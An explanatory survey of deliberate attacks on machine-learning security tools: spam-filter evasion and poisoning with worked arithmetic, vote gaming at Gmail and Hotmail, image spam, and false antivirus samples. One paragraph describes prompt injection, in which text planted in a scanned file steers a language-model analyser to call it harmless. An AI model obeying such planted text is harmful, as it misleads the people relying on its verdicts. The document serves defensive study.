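# Deliberate Attacks on Machine Learning Systems in Use: Recorded Cases and What They Show

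## How a learned filter works and how it can be attacked

Much of the software that keeps abuse out of email, computers and bank accounts relies on machine learning. An engineer collects examples of harmful and harmless items, and a program fits a statistical pattern to them, then uses it to sort new items. A learner is a system whose decisions come from patterns fitted to example data and not only from rules written by hand. A learned security tool is a learner that detects or blocks abuse, such as a spam filter, a malware detector, or a face check that compares a live image with a passport photograph.

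Spammers, virus writers and fraudsters make money when a learned security tool errs, and some of them try to cause those errors. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the first attacks on training data targeted security software: a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and a spam classifier in 2008.

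A learned filter can make two kinds of error, and attackers can use both. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter labels harmful, such as a real bill sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful item that it labels harmless. A spammer wants false negatives, while a merchant might want false positives so that a competitor's orders go missing.

### Training, feedback and retraining

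*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a word-counting spam filter that Graham wrote for his own mail. To train it, he used two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of good mail. The program counted how often each word occurred in each collection and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing that word was spam. When a new message arrived, the program took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from neutral, combined them into a single probability, and treated the message as spam if the result was above 0.9. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no good ones, though this was only on his own mail. He had deliberately counted every occurrence in good mail twice to make the filter less likely to block good messages, because he thought that for most users losing a legitimate email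 was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam message.

The user's choices then update the filter. Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one ordinary and one for spam. Whatever the user deletes as spam joins the spam collection, and everything else joins the good one. This changes the counts and therefore how the filter classifies later mail. Large mail services apply the same principle to reports from many users.

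An operator can hardly skip this step. In *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, one of a series of posts on Google's defences, Bursztein explains that attacks constantly change, so old training data goes stale and the operator has to retrain continually. He adds that accurate examples of attacks are hard to collect because attackers hide what they do. An operator therefore has good reason to rely on user reports, even though some of the users are spammers.

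Outsiders have access to this cycle at four points without breaking into anything. They write the messages the filter classifies. Some of those messages end up in the training data. Anyone with an account can use the buttons that label messages. A spammer with a mailbox at the same service can send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. Vassilev and colleagues also list control of the model's internal parameters and control of its source code, but to get either, an attacker usually has to be a supplier, take part in the training or break in.

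### One message, seven words

The arithmetic behind such a filter goes by the name naive Bayes. For each word the filter holds a likelihood ratio:

ratio of a word = (share of spam messages that contain it) ÷ (share of good messages that contain it)

A ratio above 1 points towards spam and a ratio below 1 points towards good mail. To judge a message, the filter starts from prior odds, which express how likely spam is before anyone has read a word, and multiplies them by the ratio of each word it finds:

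odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

probability of spam = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent, which they aren't. What follows assumes even prior odds, 1 to 1, as Graham's formula in effect does. In his mail, one word had a spam probability of 0.97 and another 0.99, or odds of about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives roughly 3,200 to 1, which is the 99.97% that he printed.

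Suppose a spam message contains two telling words, with ratios of 20 and 5. The odds are 20 × 5 = 100 to 1, a probability of 99%, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds five ordinary words, each three times as common in good mail as in spam, so each has a ratio of 1/3. Together they multiply the odds by 1/243, which lowers them to 0.41 to 1, a probability of 29%, and the message goes to the inbox. At Graham's threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, three ordinary words would have been enough.

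This is evasion, which means changing an input so that an already trained system misjudges it. The message does not change the filter's counts. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe practical limits on evasion in *The security of machine learning*. The spammer needs some way to learn whether the altered message got through, and every alteration may reduce sales, since a diluted pitch persuades fewer people. Graham trusted that personal filters would be a further obstacle. If each filter learns from its owner's mail, the words that count as ordinary differ from person to person, and a spammer who has tuned a message to one filter knows little about the others.

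### Changing what the filter learns

Poisoning means changing the data a system learns from so that its later judgements are wrong.

Suppose a filter has learned from 100 spam and 100 good messages. The word "invoice" occurs in 1 of the spam messages and 10 of the good ones, so its ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1, and the filter treats it as strong evidence that a message is good. An attacker then sends 20 obvious spam messages that also contain "invoice", and the filter learns them as spam. The word now occurs in 21 of 120 spam messages, a share of 0.175, which raises its ratio to 1.75. Before the attack, a genuine bill that also contained a somewhat suspicious word, with a ratio of 6, had odds of 0.6 to 1 of being spam, or 38%. After the attack, its odds are 10.5 to 1, or 91%, and a filter using Graham's threshold would send it to the spam folder.

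The attacker in this case did not set or change any labels. The 20 messages were spam, and honest users or careful staff would have labeled them as spam.

False labels can also do the opposite and make a spam word look harmless. "Prize" occurs in 30 of the 100 spam messages and 1 of the 100 good ones, a ratio of 30. A spammer sends 50 spam messages containing the word to accounts he controls and reports them all as good. "Prize" now occurs in 51 of 150 good messages, a share of 0.34, while its share of spam messages is still 0.30. The ratio has dropped to 0.88, so the word has gone from strong evidence of spam to slight evidence against it. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) calls this model skewing, meaning poisoning that moves the boundary between good and bad in the attacker's favour.

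Bursztein pairs it with feedback weaponization, the use of ratings or abuse reports to make a system penalise legitimate people or content. In the mail example, a shop's rivals would file many spam reports against its newsletters. Bursztein classes this as poisoning, which fits if the system trains on the reports. Some systems, however, count complaints and apply a penalty at a fixed number, in which case the rivals have exploited a rule and not a learned model.

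The small collections make all of this look cheaper than it is. With 4,000 messages on each side, as Graham had, the same two shifts would take 800 messages and 2,000 false reports. What matters is the share of the training data that an attacker controls, and theory gives a rough idea of how large it must be. Kearns and Li proved in 1993, in a result that Barreno and colleagues restate, that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε once

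β ≥ ε ÷ (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10%, the bound is about 9% of the examples. It applies to the worst case in one formal model of learning, and a particular filter may fail at a much lower percentage. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely studied spam filter, useless.

### Sorting the attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learners along three axes, each of them independent of the others.

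Influence describes what the attacker can manipulate. A causative attack changes the training data, whereas an exploratory attack manipulates only the inputs to the trained system. Violation describes the type of harm. An integrity attack gets harmful items through as false negatives, while an availability attack denies people use of the system, usually by causing false positives. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one particular item, to indiscriminate attacks, which can use any item from a broad class.

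The 2010 paper lists only two kinds of violation, integrity and availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), by some of the same researchers, added privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from a learner. It also narrowed availability violations to those that cause so many errors, of either kind, that the system is no longer usable. This matters for the "invoice" example, because a few missing bills would hardly make a mail service unusable, though they might for the one firm that was waiting for them.

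| Step | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary words added to a spam message | Inputs only | Integrity | Targeted if this one message must arrive, indiscriminate if any spam will do |
| "Invoice" learned as a spam word | Training | Availability | Targeted at one firm's bills; indiscriminate if the attacker does it with a large vocabulary |
| "Prize" spam reported as good | Training | Integrity | Indiscriminate, since every later message with the word benefits |
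| Test messages sent to discover a person's word ratios | Inputs only | Privacy | Targeted at that person |

Graham's filter shows why the privacy row is plausible. It had learned that "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was a near-certain sign of good mail, so anyone able to test the filter one word at a time could have found out what Graham wrote about.

In this scheme, an exploratory availability attack causes mass disruption through inputs alone. Barreno and colleagues found few such attacks on learning components. They suspected that an attacker who wants to shut a system down but cannot influence its training will find easier ways. Their example is a spam run with a forged sender's address, which floods the address's owner with bounced messages and angry replies without deceiving a filter. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that spammers' known attacks on filters in use were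 mostly exploratory integrity attacks, or evasion.

In prompt injection, a later form of attack through inputs, an attacker places text in material that a language model will read, intending the model to take it as an instruction. This became relevant to security once companies built language-model analysers, tools that give a file, script or email to a large language model and use its answer in a verdict. The model receives the operator's request and the suspicious file as one stretch of text, so a sentence in the file may steer its answer. The attacker doesn't need to shift word counts or change training data, so the attack falls in the same class on the influence axis as the five ordinary words. The type of violation depends on the planted instruction. An instruction to declare the file harmless, for example, is an integrity attack, but Vassilev and colleagues also list prompt injection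 under availability and privacy.

Anyone who builds a filter has to decide which of these attacks it should withstand. A threat model records that decision by describing the attackers' goals, knowledge, access and budget. Barreno and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training algorithm. They say they would rather overestimate attackers than underestimate them, a preference other researchers dispute.

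### Deliberate, aimed at a learner, effective

Learned systems fail often, usually without an attacker. A recorded failure counts as a successful attack on a learned system only if the interference was deliberate, targeted a learned component, and changed what the system did.

A filter's data often doesn't show whether anyone meant to harm it. Suppose swindlers who have never thought about spam filters start sending fake bills, and 20 of their messages reach the spam collection. "Invoice" now appears in 21 of 120 spam messages, the same as after the poisoner's attack. This is drift, a change in the world that the data reflects. Most learning methods assume that future items will resemble the training examples, and Barreno and colleagues note that real sources of data often break this assumption even without an attacker. Users who press buttons carelessly make intent even harder to judge.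 According to *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a paper on chatbots that learn from their users, any public system can be expected to receive a mixture of careful feedback, careless feedback and feedback from people who deliberately teach it bad behaviour.

Evasion can also happen by accident. Graham published a spam message that got through his filter because it was full of terms from programming, his own profession. By his account, this was chance. The filter cannot distinguish this message from the one with five added words, so proof of intent has to come from other evidence, such as many accounts acting in coordination, a message that serves no purpose except to be learned, a payment, or a confession.

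An attack on a security product may not target its learner, because these products also contain rules that people wrote by hand. Graham found that a one-line rule, which blocked every message containing "click", caught 79.7% of his spam with 1.2% false positives. A spammer can get past it by leaving out the word. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes how spammers used odd spellings, with digits and symbols in place of letters, against the filters of that time. Such spellings defeat a fixed list of words, but they may well backfire against a learned filter, since they hardly ever occur in good mail and soon become stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word. Somebody who steals an administrator's password and adds an address to the list of trusted senders has defeated the product without attacking the learner. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional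 computer security.

In many recorded cases, the evidence is weakest on whether the attack had an effect. An attempt may change nothing, or it may change the learner without changing its verdicts. After the 50 false reports, "prize" has a ratio of 0.88, yet a message that contains it along with the words rated 20 and 5 still has odds of 88 to 1, or a 99% probability, of being spam. Even a wrong verdict may not decide the outcome. According to Bursztein, Gmail combines a reputation system with several different classifiers and other techniques, so a message that gets past one component may still be caught by another. Establishing an effect requires knowing the final decision and, preferably, what the same system would have decided without the interference.

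### What the records can prove

Operators of mail services and social networks hold the best evidence on all three questions. They have the logs, can see accounts acting together, and know when they retrained their filters. But they also choose what to publish. A company may report an attack without saying whether its filter changed, or leave out the details an outsider would need to check the claim.

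Reports from the antivirus industry often come with the file itself, so a second laboratory can examine it and run a detector on it. It is harder to establish who made the file and why. The firms that publish these reports compete with one another, which is a reason for caution when one accuses another.

Police and court files are most useful for details that technical records cover poorly, because a prosecutor has to show who acted, with what intent, and usually what they gained. But a court doesn't need to find out which part of a face check failed, or whether a clerk or a program approved the picture, so a judgment may prove the fraud without making clear what role the learned model played. These files also cover only the people who were caught.

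Hostile text in malware is good evidence of what its writer was aiming at, because a sentence addressed to a language model has no function for the computer that runs the program. However, a researcher testing a defence might plant the same sentence. The file doesn't show whether any analyser read the text or how it answered.

Researchers' tests measure the effect of an attack, which other records do not. The tester knows the system's output before and after the change and can repeat the trial, so the effect is seldom in doubt. But a test can't establish that any criminal has used the same attack, or would bother to when an easier method works.

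Incident collections gather cases from news stories, company statements and research, so they can show that a type of attack has appeared in several places. Their totals depend on what people notice and choose to report, and each entry is no more reliable than its source. A laboratory demonstration and a theft may each count as one incident.

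## What email and social media operators have reported

Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, described them in May 2018. The spammers reported masses of spam as not spam, hoping the filter would learn from the reports. By his account, some of the most advanced spammer groups try this regularly.

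These attempts were almost certainly deliberate, since ordinary users don't mark spam as legitimate in bulk, and Bursztein identifies the learned filter as the target. He doesn't say how many false reports arrived, whether any of the four attempts changed how Gmail classified mail, or how much spam reached users as a result.

### Why report buttons attract spammers

A "not spam" button is useful because it lets users alert the operator to the filter's mistakes. Reports that contradict the filter are therefore the most informative, but they are also the ones spammers want to forge. If the operator ignored them, forged reports would have no effect, but the operator would also stop learning about false positives. The operator can't check each report by hand because a large service receives too many and the messages are private.

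Microsoft had reported the same attack years earlier. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), who managed safety services at Microsoft, announced that the company had sued Boris Mizhen and others over what it believed to be one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail, its webmail service. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts, hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand, and abused two free services meant to help Microsoft tell spam from legitimate mail. Scarrow also wrote that Hotmail's spam filter was continuing to work against the scheme.

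According to Virus Bulletin (2010), a security publication, an associate of Mizhen's argued that the messages weren't spam, because many users had moved them out of their junk folders. That argument would be fair if those users' votes were genuine, but Microsoft alleged that the defendants had paid for them. Genuine and paid votes look the same in a count, so Microsoft needed evidence about who owned the accounts.

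Spammers can also manipulate filters without hiring people. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of voting data from a large, unnamed webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots (automated programs) to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. They wrote that this "vote gaming" confused the provider's filters, so the internet addresses the spam came from could keep sending for longer.

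Their detection method grouped accounts by clustering, a way of finding sets of similar items without labelled examples. It flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. At that rate, the method wrongly flags 1,700 of every million innocent accounts, which matters if the provider then locks them. The researchers reported that their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which look for accounts that send spam and so have little to detect in an account that only votes.

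### Protecting the training data

Bursztein recommends limiting the share of the training data that any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Suppose honest users send a mail service a million "not spam" reports, never more than five each, and a spammer with 1,000 accounts sends 500 from each. The spammer's 500,000 reports make up a third of the total. If the service counts at most five reports per account, only 5,000 of them count, or about 0.5% of the total. To supply a third again, the spammer would need 100,000 accounts.

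A gentler version gives each further report from the same account less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before it, an account's reports can never together outweigh two full reports, however many it sends.

Such limits make the attack more expensive but don't rule it out, because a spammer can get more accounts. A cap that requires 100,000 accounts would not have stopped someone with the millions that Microsoft alleged. According to Bursztein, limiting how often one account or address can act has had the side effect of encouraging criminals to create fake accounts and hijack computers, and a busy black market now sells both accounts and addresses.

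Some false reports will therefore get into the training data, so the operator needs a way to detect their effects. Bursztein suggests comparing each newly trained model with its predecessor on the same traffic. In a dark launch, both models classify live messages, but the operator acts only on the old model's verdicts. If the new model would deliver a class of mail that the old one blocks, engineers can find out why before any user receives it. They can also try the new model on a fraction of live traffic or on past messages.

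This works best against a sudden shift. Retraining is supposed to change some verdicts, so a patient attacker who moves the boundary a little each time may cause no more disagreement than an ordinary update. To help catch gradual shifts, engineers collect known attacks and normal content into a fixed test set, which a new model has to classify correctly before it goes into use. Because the test stays the same while the models change, many small shifts eventually add up to a failure. But if a spammer has skewed the model only for a kind of message that isn't in the test, the model will still pass.

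Bursztein presents these measures as advice to people building such systems. He doesn't report which of them, if any, stopped the four attempts on Gmail.

### Ratings and complaints as weapons

The defences against skewing protect a filter from people who want their own mail to get through. Feedback weaponization has a different victim. Bursztein's main example is from 2017, when users of the message board 4chan tried to ruin the standing of CNN's mobile app in Google's and Apple's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings.

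Digiday's *CNN's mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters* reports that the campaign began on July 5 with a 4chan thread calling for one-star reviews, and that people copied its instructions to other boards. Within nine hours, the app had more than 2,000 one-star reviews. On July 10, CNN released an update that reset the app's rating count in Apple's store. People immediately called for a new wave, and more than 95% of the reviews of the new version gave it one star.

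Press reports differ on how far the CNN app's ratings fell. Digiday put the app at one star in both stores. Wyrich's *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews* reported that the Android version was still at 3.8 on the Friday morning, although most of its recent reviews gave one star. The Washington Examiner's *CNN app savaged as ‘fake news’ by reviewers* reported a one-star rating in Apple's store from 2,286 reviewers.

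The number of existing ratings may explain much of the difference. Adding 2,000 one-star ratings to 100 older ratings that average 4 lowers the average to 1.14, but adding them to 100,000 such ratings lowers it only to 3.94. Wyrich noted that the flood of reviews in Apple's store concerned the current version, while earlier versions had a normal mix. When the count restarts with each version, the average is easy to shift because it includes few ratings, and a small training set is easy to poison for the same reason.

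The campaign was deliberate, and it changed the rating that Apple showed to customers. But that rating is an average, so the case would count as an attack on a learned system only if a store's ranking model had learned from the ratings and changed its behaviour. Neither Bursztein nor the press reports establish that this happened. It is also unknown whether CNN lost downloads.

It also wasn't obvious which reviews Google should remove. Digiday reported that Google was working with CNN's developers to identify spammy reviews, but that accusing an app of spreading "fake news" didn't break the store's rules. A spammer who reports his own spam as good mail is lying about the message, but many of CNN's reviewers may have sincerely disliked CNN, and coordination alone doesn't make an opinion false.

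Bursztein advises against linking feedback directly to punishment. He recommends that operators first judge whether the feedback is authentic and then combine it with other evidence. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake feedback. Google saw many cases in which attackers bought fake approval for innocent people's content, either to hide their own among it or to get those people penalised, so a rule that bans anyone with hundreds of fake likes would help such attackers.

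Email providers still penalize senders when users complain about them. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced new standards for bulk senders, whose effects Word to the Wise, an email consultancy, described in January 2025. The standards require senders to keep complaints below 0.3%, which is 30 complaints for a shop that sends a newsletter to 10,000 people. This limit gives honest users power over senders who annoy them, but it also resembles the direct link Bursztein warned about, unless the provider discounts coordinated complaints. However, a rival who pushed a shop over the limit would be exploiting a fixed rule rather than a machine learning system.

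### What the filter reads and what the person sees

Spammers who can't influence the training data can still change the message. An email can have several parts. Some years before 2018, a spammer noticed that when the same part appeared more than once, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer then added an invisible first part listing many reputable websites. The recipient saw only the spam message, but the filter also received the list.

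Bursztein treats hidden padding as a form of keyword stuffing, and in principle it is the same as adding five ordinary words. But hidden padding doesn't dilute the sales pitch, so a spammer can use as much of it as he likes. The weakness was as much in how the message was displayed as in the classifier, so an operator could fix it by having the classifier judge only what the user will see. Bursztein calls the trick an attempt to evade detection and doesn't say how many of the messages got through.

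Image spam contained text that a person could read but the filter couldn't. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the trick to 2005, when spammers began putting their message inside an attached picture. Filters that examined words, whether by fixed rules or learned counts, then had little or none of the message to examine. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* reported figures from IronPort, an email security company that sold newer filters. Image spam had grown from less than 1% of all spam in June 2005 to more than 12% a year later, and IronPort claimed that 78% of it passed through older filters.

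In 2006, developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that many organisations used, responded to spam that hid its text in pictures. *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) described a plug-in that used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text and then compared it with a list of suspect words. Spammers were already misspelling words inside their pictures, so the developers made the comparison accept near matches. Spammers then added a light scatter of dots behind the letters, which people could ignore but the OCR software couldn't, so the developers added a step that removed small specks first.

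SpamAssassin already had rules against image spam, and the newer messages avoided them. Edge took this as a sign that spammers were testing their messages on the program, which anyone could download and run in private, before sending them. In a comment below the article, the plug-in's developer said that his team tried to keep the plug-in's internals secret for this reason but didn't expect that to work forever. He put more trust in the spammers' need to attract customers, because a picture that is hard for software to read is also less appealing to a buyer.

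Another reader suggested passing the extracted text to SpamAssassin's naive Bayes classifier, expecting the reading software to keep making the same odd mistakes, which would become strong signs of spam. The developer disagreed. He wrote that the mistakes varied with colour, font and size, and that the output contained so much junk that it would make the classifier ineffective. The word list therefore stayed separate from the classifier. Distorting the letters defeated the reading software and the hand-compiled word list, but the classifier had already lost access to the text when spammers moved it into a picture.

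In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) measured how much distorting the text in images helped spam evade the filter. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and by default blocks a message whose total exceeds 5. The researchers used a simple OCR plug-in that added 3 points if it found a listed word, which was not enough to block a message on its own. They replaced the images in 1,779 real spam emails with their own, which they distorted in three ways and at ten levels, always keeping the text readable to people.

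The plug-in recognised every message when the pictures were undistorted. At full strength, two of the three kinds of distortion reduced its detection rate to zero, and the third reduced it to about 66%. When the plug-in failed, the whole filter, with its learned classifier and internet address checks switched on, still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages by using other features of the emails.

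The researchers then tested the filter on the spammers' own pictures, adding 253 emails that had more than one picture attached. The full filter caught 80.8% of this spam without the plug-in and 86.8% with it. The plug-in recognised only about a quarter of the messages, and the filter would have caught most of those anyway. By this measure, the spammers had largely evaded the text reader but gained little by doing so. This result may overstate SpamAssassin's performance. The classifier had learned spam from the researchers' own mailboxes, which also supplied the test messages, but had learned good mail from Enron's emails, so it could have picked up features of the mailboxes as well as features of spam.

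Image spam then declined. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) put it at nearly 52% of all spam at its peak in January 2007, 37% in March and 16% in May. Securelist, a site run by the antivirus company Kaspersky, reported a fall from 33% in January to 18.8% in June. Both companies reported a decline, but their January figures differ by about 19 percentage points, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on whose mail a company sees.

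Kaspersky attributed the decline to better filters, including those of companies like itself. That may well be right, and Biggio and Roli add that researchers had developed learned detectors that looked for visual features of spam pictures without trying to read the text in them. But Symantec also saw more spam that linked to pictures stored elsewhere, so some of the decline probably came from spammers switching to links.

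### Hiding the verdict from the sender

A spammer with a copy of SpamAssassin can see the score it gives each draft, but a company that runs its own service can withhold that information. Bursztein advises operators to limit how many messages a sender can test, and to delay feedback and return as little of it as possible, for instance by never sending a confidence score or a detailed error code. These measures make trial and error slower and less informative, although a spammer with a Gmail account can still check whether a test message reached the inbox.

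*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's defences against spam with the help of a co-author at Meta, Facebook's parent company. It gives the example of a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. At Facebook, the model that examines the post's content is the last of four layers of defence. Much academic research assumes instead that the spammer faces one classifier, which examines the post and immediately returns a verdict.

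The first layer checks whether a program is performing the action. It blocks bots and scripts, which also stops the usual laboratory attack of sending a model many slightly different inputs in a short time. The second layer checks for fake or hijacked accounts, the source of most abuse. The third looks at behaviour, such as how quickly an account acts and how it interacts with other people. Models for nudity, hate speech and other forbidden content examine the post itself only after these checks. If the earlier layers work well, most of the remaining abuse is small-scale and comes from real users.

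If a post had a 30% chance of passing each of the four layers, and the layers were independent, fewer than 1 in 100 such posts would pass all four. Real layers are less independent, because a person who posts by hand from a genuine account with years of normal use may pass the first three together. But spammers need volume, which requires the automation and the many accounts that those layers are designed to detect.

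A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, so he doesn't know whether to change the picture, the account or the pace of posting, and has to try many things. Each layer can contain hand-written rules and several kinds of learned model, and the layers share information. An account that looks suspicious, but not enough to block, may get a lower limit on its activity. A separate stage then chooses the response, which might be a ban, removal of the post, a test that the user is human, or no action for now. The same post can get different responses at different times, for reasons the attacker doesn't control.

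These layers make the system harder for attackers to understand, and they also make recorded cases harder to interpret. When a post gets through, the failure may lie with a rule, a learned model or the stage that delayed action. Facebook could trace the cause in its logs, but an outsider who sees the post online can't tell whether anyone fooled a learned model. Complexity doesn't guarantee strength either. In the same paper, simple changes to phishing pages confused a commercial detector built from several models.

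### What operators leave out

Even with their logs, operators can count only the attacks they detect. Bursztein's figure of four is a minimum, and Ramachandran and colleagues developed their method because existing methods could not detect vote-gaming accounts. A successful skewing attack might make an operator's filter slightly worse and leave no sign of a campaign.

The published accounts are also selective. Microsoft described the Hotmail scheme when it went to court, so it had a reason to stress how large and deliberate the scheme was. Bursztein wrote an overview for engineers and said he was leaving out technical detail; one item in his list of Gmail's defences is "a few other secret techniques". Apruzzese and colleagues explain what each of Facebook's layers does but not how much abuse each one stops. Operators have good reason to withhold such details. If Google published how far false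 reports moved Gmail's filter, spammers could work out how many more to send.

Hardly anyone can check the operators' claims. SpamAssassin is the exception among these cases, because Biggio and colleagues could run the filter themselves with a component switched on or off. Google could run an equivalent test on Gmail by training the filter once with the false reports and once without them, then comparing the verdicts. Researchers have measured the damage from poisoned training mail only on filters they trained themselves. The accounts of Gmail and Facebook date from 2018 and 2022, and both companies may have changed their defences since.

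## False samples and detector testing in the antivirus industry

Antivirus companies also depend on outsiders, many of them competitors, to tell them what is harmful. By 2010, the industry was dealing with tens of thousands of new malware variants a day, according to the antivirus company Panda Security. No firm could examine them all by hand, so companies swapped samples, licensed one another's detection engines and used VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus scanners and shares the files and results with security companies.

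*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how Microsoft automated malware analysis and signature writing. Microsoft's programs collect samples, telemetry (data that customers' computers send back) and other companies' verdicts. They use their analysis of each file, together with its reputation, to decide whether it is malicious and which malware family it belongs to. Another program then generates a signature, a pattern the antivirus product uses to recognise the file and, if the pattern is broad enough, related files.

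Suppose an attacker alters a copy of a common printer program so that it looks malicious, and uploads it. The automated system correctly flags the altered copy, but the signature it generates may match a part of the file that is also in the genuine program. If it does, customers' computers quarantine the genuine program after the next update, and other companies copy the verdict. A single false positive can create a lot of engineering work for an antivirus company and sometimes leaves customers with lost data or unusable systems, according to the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives (*False Alarm Test September 2025*, 2025).

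### Copied verdicts

Magazine comparisons gave vendors a reason besides workload to copy each other's detections, according to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, an article by Kaspersky Lab. Testers ran the products on hundreds of thousands of files but could verify only some of them. They classified the rest by the reputation of the source and by the scanners' own verdicts. A product could therefore lose points for correctly passing a harmless file that its competitors had flagged.

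The article describes two demonstrations. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky Lab repeated the test for journalists in Moscow in January 2010 with 20 harmless files, ten of which it labelled as malicious. After ten days, other companies were detecting all ten, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file. Kaspersky Lab conceded that some products had probably flagged the files independently, through aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files). Results for the ten unlabelled files could have shown how often that happened, but the article doesn't give them.

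ESET, a competitor, replied in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that more was involved than blind trust in Kaspersky Lab. A researcher from each company soon agreed, writing jointly in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false positives spread from one vendor to another and can seriously bias comparative tests.

A harmless file from Panda provides better evidence of copying. Panda published it in March 2010 so that customers could check their connection to its servers, which it had deliberately set to flag the file. On 20 March, Kaspersky Lab's scanner identified the file as Bredolab, an unrelated piece of malware. By the end of the month, five other products were using the same name, and more followed in April and May. The companies are unlikely to have all chosen the same wrong malware family independently, even if each might have found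 such a small, unusual program suspicious. There was no attacker, and Kaspersky Lab withdrew its detection after Panda wrote about the case.

Even matching names don't always mean copying, because some products share an engine. According to AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2011), five other products used Bitdefender's engine, alone or alongside another. So one mistake at Bitdefender could appear as six detections, enough to convince a competitor that waits for three others to agree.

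Dr.Web, Kaspersky Lab's main competitor in Russia, got similar results without giving a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of the products did so a week later.

### The altered files of 2012 and 2013

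In November 2012, Kaspersky Lab's products blocked three genuine programs: the software for the games store Steam, a game centre from Mail.ru, and QQ, a Chinese messaging program. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), the company's co-founder, explained in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that somebody had spent several months uploading slightly modified copies of these programs with pieces of malicious code in them. Kaspersky Lab's system classified several dozen of these files as malicious and stored them. When the software makers released new versions, the system blocked them because they were very similar to the stored copies.

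Jia and Batchelder (2013) reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that Microsoft had the same trouble on 7 March 2013, when its antivirus software blocked three harmless programs, including an installer for a Brother printer. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. A day earlier, Microsoft's automated systems had taken in hundreds of altered clean files containing fragments of detection patterns from Microsoft and other companies.

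In their slides, Batchelder and Jia report about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. Microsoft had never seen any of them in ordinary circulation. A partner that had copied one of Microsoft's signatures also copied its false positive. About 2,000 junk files followed from the end of April and nearly caused another false positive.

The interference was clearly deliberate, since an accident would not put fragments of several companies' detection patterns into hundreds of harmless files. It also had an effect, and Microsoft's evidence for this is better than most operators' because the company was admitting an embarrassing mistake and gave a date, the names of the blocked programs and a rough number of customers. It is less clear whether the attacker meant to stop people from printing. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was looking for weaknesses in the automation, in which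 case the blocked printing may have been a by-product. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used Microsoft's products against a chosen victim, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

Microsoft added a check for altered clean files and a stricter method of matching. It also wanted companies that share samples to vouch for where the samples came from. Two of the crafted files had reached the collection that the testing laboratory AV-Test used in August 2013, so a product could have gained points by detecting a harmless file.

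### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported for Reuters on 14 August that two former Kaspersky Lab employees accused the company of tricking the products of Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into blocking harmless files. Nobody had publicly identified a culprit before the report. The former employees said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

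In the full Reuters report, which the Australian outlet iTnews republished as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the two sources said that the campaign had run on and off for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013, and that the company had assigned researchers to it for weeks or months at a time. They also said that Kaspersky Lab stepped up the sabotage when its public complaints in 2010 about copying changed little. Both sources spoke anonymously and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident.

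Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign against competitors. It said that the 2010 test was a one-time experiment with 20 harmless files and that the source of the 2012 attack was still unknown. Two weeks later, Reuters asked about emails it had obtained from anonymous sources. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine and repeated its denial. According to the headline of the Reuters story, which KrebsOnSecurity linked to, an email showed that Kaspersky had threatened to "rub out" a rival.

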